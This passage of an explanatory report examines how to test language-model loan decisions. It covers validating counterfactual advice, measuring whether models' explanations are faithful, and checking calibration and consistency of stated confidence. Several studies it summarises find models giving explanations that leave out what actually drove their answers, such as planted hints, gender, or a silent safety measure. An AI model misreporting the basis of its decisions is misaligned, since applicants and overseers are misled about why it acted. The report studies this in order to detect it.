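If the record gives a ratio of 10, the advice works, but the applicant has to cut the payments by 9,000 euros a year when 3,000 would have been enough. Some people would take years to do this, and others would give up on a loan they could have got. An excessive counterfactual is also harder to detect than an invalid one, which the applicant discovers when the lender refuses again. With excessive advice, the applicant gets the loan and never learns that a smaller cut would have been enough.

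### Rerunning the model before sending the record

The simplest safeguard is for the lender's program to put the counterfactual into the application, run the model on it in a fresh context and send the record only if the model approves. This would catch the ratio of 35 but not the ratio of 10, which passes. The program can deal with excessive changes by repeatedly halving the gap between a value that fails and one that works:

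| Run | Debt ratio tested | Decision | Closest ratio must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Approved | From 25 to 39 |
| 2 | 33 | Refused | From 25 to 32 |
| 3 | 29 | Approved | From 29 to 32 |
| 4 | 31 | Refused | 29 or 30 |
| 5 | 30 | Approved | 30 |

When language models weren't asked to keep changes small, nearly all the counterfactuals they wrote in Mayne and colleagues' tests were valid. A lender can therefore ask for any change that works and let the program shrink it. If the model's decisions vary, the program can run each ratio ten times and require nine approvals. That takes 50 calls, far fewer than the 440 that AlMarri and colleagues needed to calculate the SHAP values for one loan.

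The method assumes that the decision changes only once between 10 and 40. A complex model's decision may change more than once, so the program should also test a few lower ratios. The method finds the smallest change in one factor rather than the smallest overall, but repeating it for income and years in the job would give the applicant three options.

A second language model could check the advice instead. In Arunkumar V's experiment, GPT-6 Luna did this well when asked whether acting on an explanation would work. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, it rated most explanations highly, including many that would have led to another refusal. Rerunning the system that made the decision is still the better check, because it shows whether following the advice changes the decision.

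With many factors, the program needs to know which ones to try. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) treats this as a search for several different valid options, in which the program keeps querying the decision model and stays within a set budget. Teofili and colleagues' hybrid method, Ellmer, uses the model's own explanations to narrow the search:

1. Ask the model for factor scores with each of the three prompts.
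2. List the highest-scoring half of the attributes from each answer, and keep the ones that appear most often.
3. If the kept attributes have too small a share of the total score, add more.
4. Run a post-hoc method such as CERTA, but let it change only the attributes on the list.

Cutting 24 factors to 12, for example, reduces the combinations to search from more than 16 million to 4,096. Ellmer's version of CERTA produced valid counterfactuals every time, as the full method did, and its factor scores were almost as faithful. According to the results section, the hybrid methods used between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens as the post-hoc methods, although the abstract reports at most about a tenfold saving. They still used more tokens than a self-explanation alone.

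Ellmer can overlook a factor that affects the decision if the model gives it a low score under all three prompts. In the hotel experiment described earlier, models relied on a hotel's position in the list without mentioning it, and a search guided by their explanations would probably have missed that factor. A lender could guard against this by running the full search on a small random sample of refusals and comparing the results.

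## Tests of the written summary and the stated confidence

A language model's written reasons usually help an outsider predict how it will decide similar cases, but they can leave out a fact that changed the decision. Its stated confidence is less informative. In a January 2026 test of 18 models, answers the models marked "high" confidence were right no more often than those they marked "medium".

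### Influences that explanations leave out

Researchers first tested models' written reasoning by planting hints. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers with methods such as adding "I think the answer is (A)" to a question. The models' written reasoning often did not mention this influence. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that reason at length before they answer. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) summarizes this research and reports that reasoning models seem to do better than other models but still have room for improvement.

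Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that newer models increasingly ignore them, and if a hint did not influence the model's answer, there is no influence for the explanation to disclose.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked for ordinary facts of a question that a model's explanations left out. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the experimenters swapped the genders and changed nothing else, so that the woman was 54, it still preferred her 70 percent of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. One explanation for the second version cited the experience that came with her age as an advantage.

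Their general method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the facts in a question and writes versions with one fact removed or changed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
3. The experimenters calculate each fact's effect from the shift in the answers.
4. They correlate these effects with how often the explanations mention each fact.

If *p* is the original probability of an answer and *p′* is its probability after the change, the effect is the sum of *p′* × ln(*p′*/*p*) over all possible answers. Suppose removing an applicant's nationality raised the chance of approval from 0.2 to 0.5. The effect would be 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or 0.22. The model's score would be lower if the summary never mentioned nationality.

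On 30 questions designed to expose social bias, the correlations were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the first set), so the results don't establish that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful.

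The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked who was generally incompetent. All three models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the incomes were removed, these two models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of income had apparently triggered a safety measure that they didn't mention in their explanations. A lending model could similarly refer an applicant to a human reviewer because the file mentions ethnicity, then write that it lacked information.

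In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects. On the social questions, telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

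A list of omissions doesn't show whether an explanation is useful overall. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this by testing whether explanations help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case:

1. The model under test answers a question with two possible answers and explains its choice.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar case, and predicts the first model's answer to the similar case.
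3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.
4. The first model answers the similar case, and the experimenters score both predictions.

The result is the *normalised simulatability gain*, the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.75 to 0.83, the gain is 0.08/0.25, or 0.32. A negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse.

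The experimenters tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all leading models at the time. They used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two cases in each pair came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two facts.

Every model's explanations improved predictions overall, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a gain of 34.7 percent. The gain varied with model size among the Qwen models, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The average gain was 42.8 percent for diabetes and only 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas, where some of the smaller models' explanations made predictions worse.

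For the Qwen models, the explanation meant for the user was a better guide than the full reasoning that preceded it, even though the explanation averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. This is encouraging for a short summary field.

The gain depends on the predictor. Explanations raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by only 4.8 points, from 79.4 percent, and Qwen3-32B's by 11.9 points, from 65.0 percent. Without an explanation, the predictors too often predicted that a small change in the case would reverse the answer, and part of the gain came from correcting this error. An experienced auditor might therefore learn less from a summary than the headline figures suggest.

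#### Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider

An explanation could also help because it is a sensible argument for the answer, even if it reveals nothing private about the model. To test this, the experimenters replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Model family | Gain with own explanations (%) | Gain with another model's (%) |
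|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped the predictors more than other models' explanations did, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was available to another model that had only the case and the answer.

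In one example from the remaining tenth, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet on her low pay in an entry-level job. When the experimenters changed her record to show a postgraduate education and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's response when they had that model's own explanation, but not when they had the other model's.

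#### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In 5.8 to 15.1 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve, killing four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its stated reason was that staying on course is generally preferable to steering into people. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar principle and made the same reversal.

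In another case, closer to lending, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than 50,000 dollars, and gave her job as an executive as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both differed, the example doesn't show which one mattered.

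These percentages may exaggerate the harm that explanations do. They include cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, and each model answered each case only once, so some reversals may be due to chance. The income data also showed no general pattern of models hiding their use of race or sex. Misleading explanations were no more common when those facts changed, but were roughly 50% more common when education changed. The models seemed to have trouble explaining how they used relevant facts, rather than to be concealing embarrassing ones.

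### Why useful explanations come with poor counterfactuals

These positive results are compatible with the poor counterfactuals in the previous section, where the difficulty was finding the exact boundary. Suppose a lending model refuses the example applicant and gives high debt as the main reason. A predictor can reasonably guess that the model would approve the same person with a debt ratio of 10. But the reason does not help the predictor decide between 30 and 31, as a minimal counterfactual requires.

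In the prediction test, the experimenters also sorted ages, working hours and other numbers into broad ranges, so nobody had to predict an exact threshold. A gain of 35 percent still leaves 65 percent of the predictor's errors in place. An applicant can use a summary to learn which factors to work on, but needs a tested counterfactual to learn how much to change them.

### Judging explanations by their use

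Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that the usual faithfulness tests work for language models at all. They raise three objections:

- A model may answer the same question differently on two runs, so a changed answer may be chance.
- Tiny changes of wording or punctuation can alter an answer, so an edit may have an effect unrelated to its content.
- A model may answer from general knowledge and ignore the input, or react to an edited text because it looks unnatural.

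The objections are valid for any test that deletes a few words and runs the model once. They are weaker against *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which the position paper cites but does not examine in detail. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured the role of chance by running two models many times and calculating the largest gain any explanation could achieve given the models' inconsistency. The limits were 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but the measured gains were about 35 percent for both, so chance explains only part of the shortfall.

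On the second objection, three versions of the prompt for Qwen3-32B gave gains between 26.3 and 29.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error, but the versions differed in little except the professional role assigned to the model. Using real cases largely answers the part of the third objection about unnatural texts. The rest of that objection is a finding about explanations. If a model's explanation cites the applicant's debt as a reason but the decision stays the same with the debt removed, the test has probably exposed a false reason, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

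They also propose judging explanations by *actionability*, meaning how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. This is worth measuring separately because, in the internship experiment described earlier, what people liked was a poor guide to what helped them.

But how useful an explanation is depends on who uses it. A loan officer can treat a summary as an argument and check it against the file, so it may be useful even if the model's decision had a different basis. An applicant may use it to decide what to change before applying again, which works only if the stated reasons match the model's behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and call actionability a complement to faithfulness. The lender would therefore still need the tests they criticise, preferably improved. They also suggest having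 language models put calculated explanations into plain words, then verifying the output. This would suit a refusal letter better, because the reasons would come from a calculation. They report no experiments on any of these uses.

### Training models to explain themselves

Doi and colleagues tried to improve explanations directly. They had two older open-weight models, Tulu-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, classify short texts, for example as positive or negative. For each text, they hid one word at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. They treated the word with the largest effect as the correct explanation and trained the model on about 50,000 such examples.

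An explanation passed the test if hiding or replacing the word it identified changed the model's answer. Training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. On the positive-or-negative task, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0 to 25.5 percent for naming the decisive word, and from 30.3 to 59.5 percent for writing a counterfactual. In one of the three combinations that didn't improve, the larger model's pass rate for counterfactuals fell from 24.3 to 19.2 percent on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the right answers without explanations improved the pass rate little or not at all.

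The design of the test partly explains the low pass rates. A text with five negative words may stay negative when one is removed, even if the model correctly named the most important one. When the task was to name a word, the training examples, which contained the word with the largest measured effect, passed only 30 to 34 percent of the time. By that standard, the smaller model's 30.0 percent after training was close to the highest rate achievable.

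Training on one type of explanation often improved the others, but only word-naming clearly carried over to new tasks, with small gains of 7.2 and 4.4 points. A lender could apply the same idea by altering past applications, measuring which factor mattered most and training the model to report it. This experiment does not show whether that would work for a summary of several sentences.

### Calculating a calibration error

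The usual test for the confidence field is calibration, introduced in the first section. To calculate a calibration error, sort the cases into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right decisions in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all cases) × |average confidence − share right|

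Here are ten invented loans that a model approved. The confidence is the stated chance that approval was right, meaning the borrower would repay.

| Stated confidence | Loans | Repaid | Share repaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. A lender that compared only the average confidence, 0.75, with the share repaid, 0.70, would miss most of it. Ten loans are far too few for a real test, since one more repayment in the first group would lower the error to 0.15.

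A low calibration error is also not enough to make the stated confidence useful. A model that gave all ten loans a confidence of 0.70 would have an error of zero, but the confidence would not help anyone decide which loans a person should check.

### What each kind of confidence measures

There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model, and they measure different things.

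| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | The model's written estimate of whatever the prompt asks about | It may have little connection with how often the model is right |
| Read the token probability | How likely the model was to write this answer next, given the text so far | It depends on the wording and on any reasoning already written |
| Repeat the run | How often the whole procedure gives the same decision | A model can make the same mistake every time |

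Only the first method can directly estimate the chance of default, if the prompt asks for it. The other two measure how likely the model is to give a particular answer. They also differ from each other when the model reasons before answering. Suppose that, after reasoning, eight runs out of ten end in a refusal and two in an approval. Agreement between runs is 0.80, but the token probability of "refused" in any of the eight may be close to 1, because the reasoning before it has already led to a refusal.

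#### Stated confidence

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives the broadest recent evidence on stated confidence. It covers 18 models, which rated their confidence as high, medium or low. Most of the questions had known right answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers that were right (%) | Accuracy that the explanation added for predictors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3 | 11.9 |
| Medium | 58.1 | 10.2 |
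| Low | 67.8 | 4.5 |

A lender that let such a model act alone whenever it reported high confidence would gain no accuracy. The questions were hard, and the figures combine strong and weak models, so a particular model may do better. But the low rating was of little practical use because the models hardly ever gave it.

The last column shows that, surprisingly, higher confidence went with more useful explanations, especially in the commercial models. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations added 16.8 points at high confidence and 2.9 at low confidence. Brom's deletion test found at most a weak link of this kind for a decision's probability. Stated confidence may be a better sign of whether to believe the summary than of whether to trust the decision, though this needs testing on loan decisions.

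#### Token probability and repeated runs

Token probabilities give a measure of confidence without asking the model for one, but they have technical problems too. A model may split its probability between "yes" and "Yes", for example, and the most likely first token may not match the answer it would go on to write.

Agreement between runs can be measured without access to the model's probabilities, but ten runs give only a rough figure. A model that refuses an applicant in half of all runs will refuse at least eight times out of ten about 5 percent of the time. Agreement is good at finding decisions that depend on chance, but it can't find an error the model repeats in every run, and explanations don't make up for this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* says that a faithful explanation should report any uncertainty about the answer, but its experiments found none that did.

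### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some errors in stated confidence can be detected without knowing any outcomes. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 that an applicant will repay and 0.6 that the same applicant will not, the two add up to 1.3, when they should add up to 1. Someone who trusted both figures would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth one euro if the applicant repays and 60 cents for a ticket worth one euro if not. Only one ticket can win, so they would lose 30 cents either way.

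Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, looked for such contradictions in seven models. They asked for the probability of a claim, its opposite, a more specific version and a more general one. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to less than 85 or more than 115 percent in 46 percent of pairs. Step-by-step reasoning did not change that figure. GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability, as it should, in only 66 percent of pairs. This last test is strict, because it counts a tie as a failure and models may round their answers to the same number.

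Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to do better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds that highly capable models can usefully be described as holding beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict a model's outputs better the more capable it is. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports that in an earlier comparison with human judges, GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1.

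Li and colleagues then ran a similar test on Jev, the typed decision model from the first section, and on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. That gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1.

| Source of the probability | Average distance from 1 | Pairs more than 0.1 away (%) | Same answer to both questions (%) |
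|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 66.5 | 41.7 |

The last column counts pairs with both probabilities on the same side of 0.5. Qwen rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 pairs, based on its first-token probabilities. A lender's program could therefore get "no" both when it asks whether to approve an applicant and when it asks whether to deny approval.

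Stated probabilities were more consistent than token probabilities here, so reading token probabilities directly is not always more reliable. The experimenters had switched off Qwen's reasoning, which may have affected both results. Jev had the smallest average error, but its probabilities for the three labels still added up to 1.14 on average. Its probability for a label also differed by about 0.09 depending on whether the question offered all three labels or asked about one, a difference that could move a case across a threshold of 0.75.

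Jev's contradictions were about five times as large as its variation between repeated calls could explain, and repeating the question would not have revealed them. A lender can check for them by asking each question in both positive and negative form. This needs no repayment data, so it also works for refused applicants.

### Recalibration on past cases

A lender with enough past outcomes can replace the model's stated confidence with the share of past decisions with similar confidence that turned out right. In the ten-loan example, a new approval with a stated confidence of 0.90 would be recorded as 0.60, and one with 0.60 would be recorded as 0.80. The same method works for token probabilities and agreement between runs. If 65 percent of past approvals with eight matching runs out of ten led to repayment, the record would show 0.65. The figure would then measure how often such decisions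 have been right rather than how often the model's runs agree.

The method needs many cases. With 100 past loans in a group and a repayment rate of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 1,000 loans, it is about 2.5. The lender also has to start again when the model, the prompt or the economy changes.

Recalibration cannot add information that the original figure lacked. Applied to the 18 models above, it would turn "high" into 0.57 and "medium" into 0.58. The calibration error would almost vanish, but the confidence field would show nearly the same number in almost every case. Recalibration may not remove contradictions either. Li and colleagues cite research in which methods that reduced calibration error left logical inconsistencies unchanged.

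Refusals produce no repayment data to recalibrate on. To get some, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse and see how many repay. These loans would probably lose money, but they would show how many of the model's refusals were mistakes.
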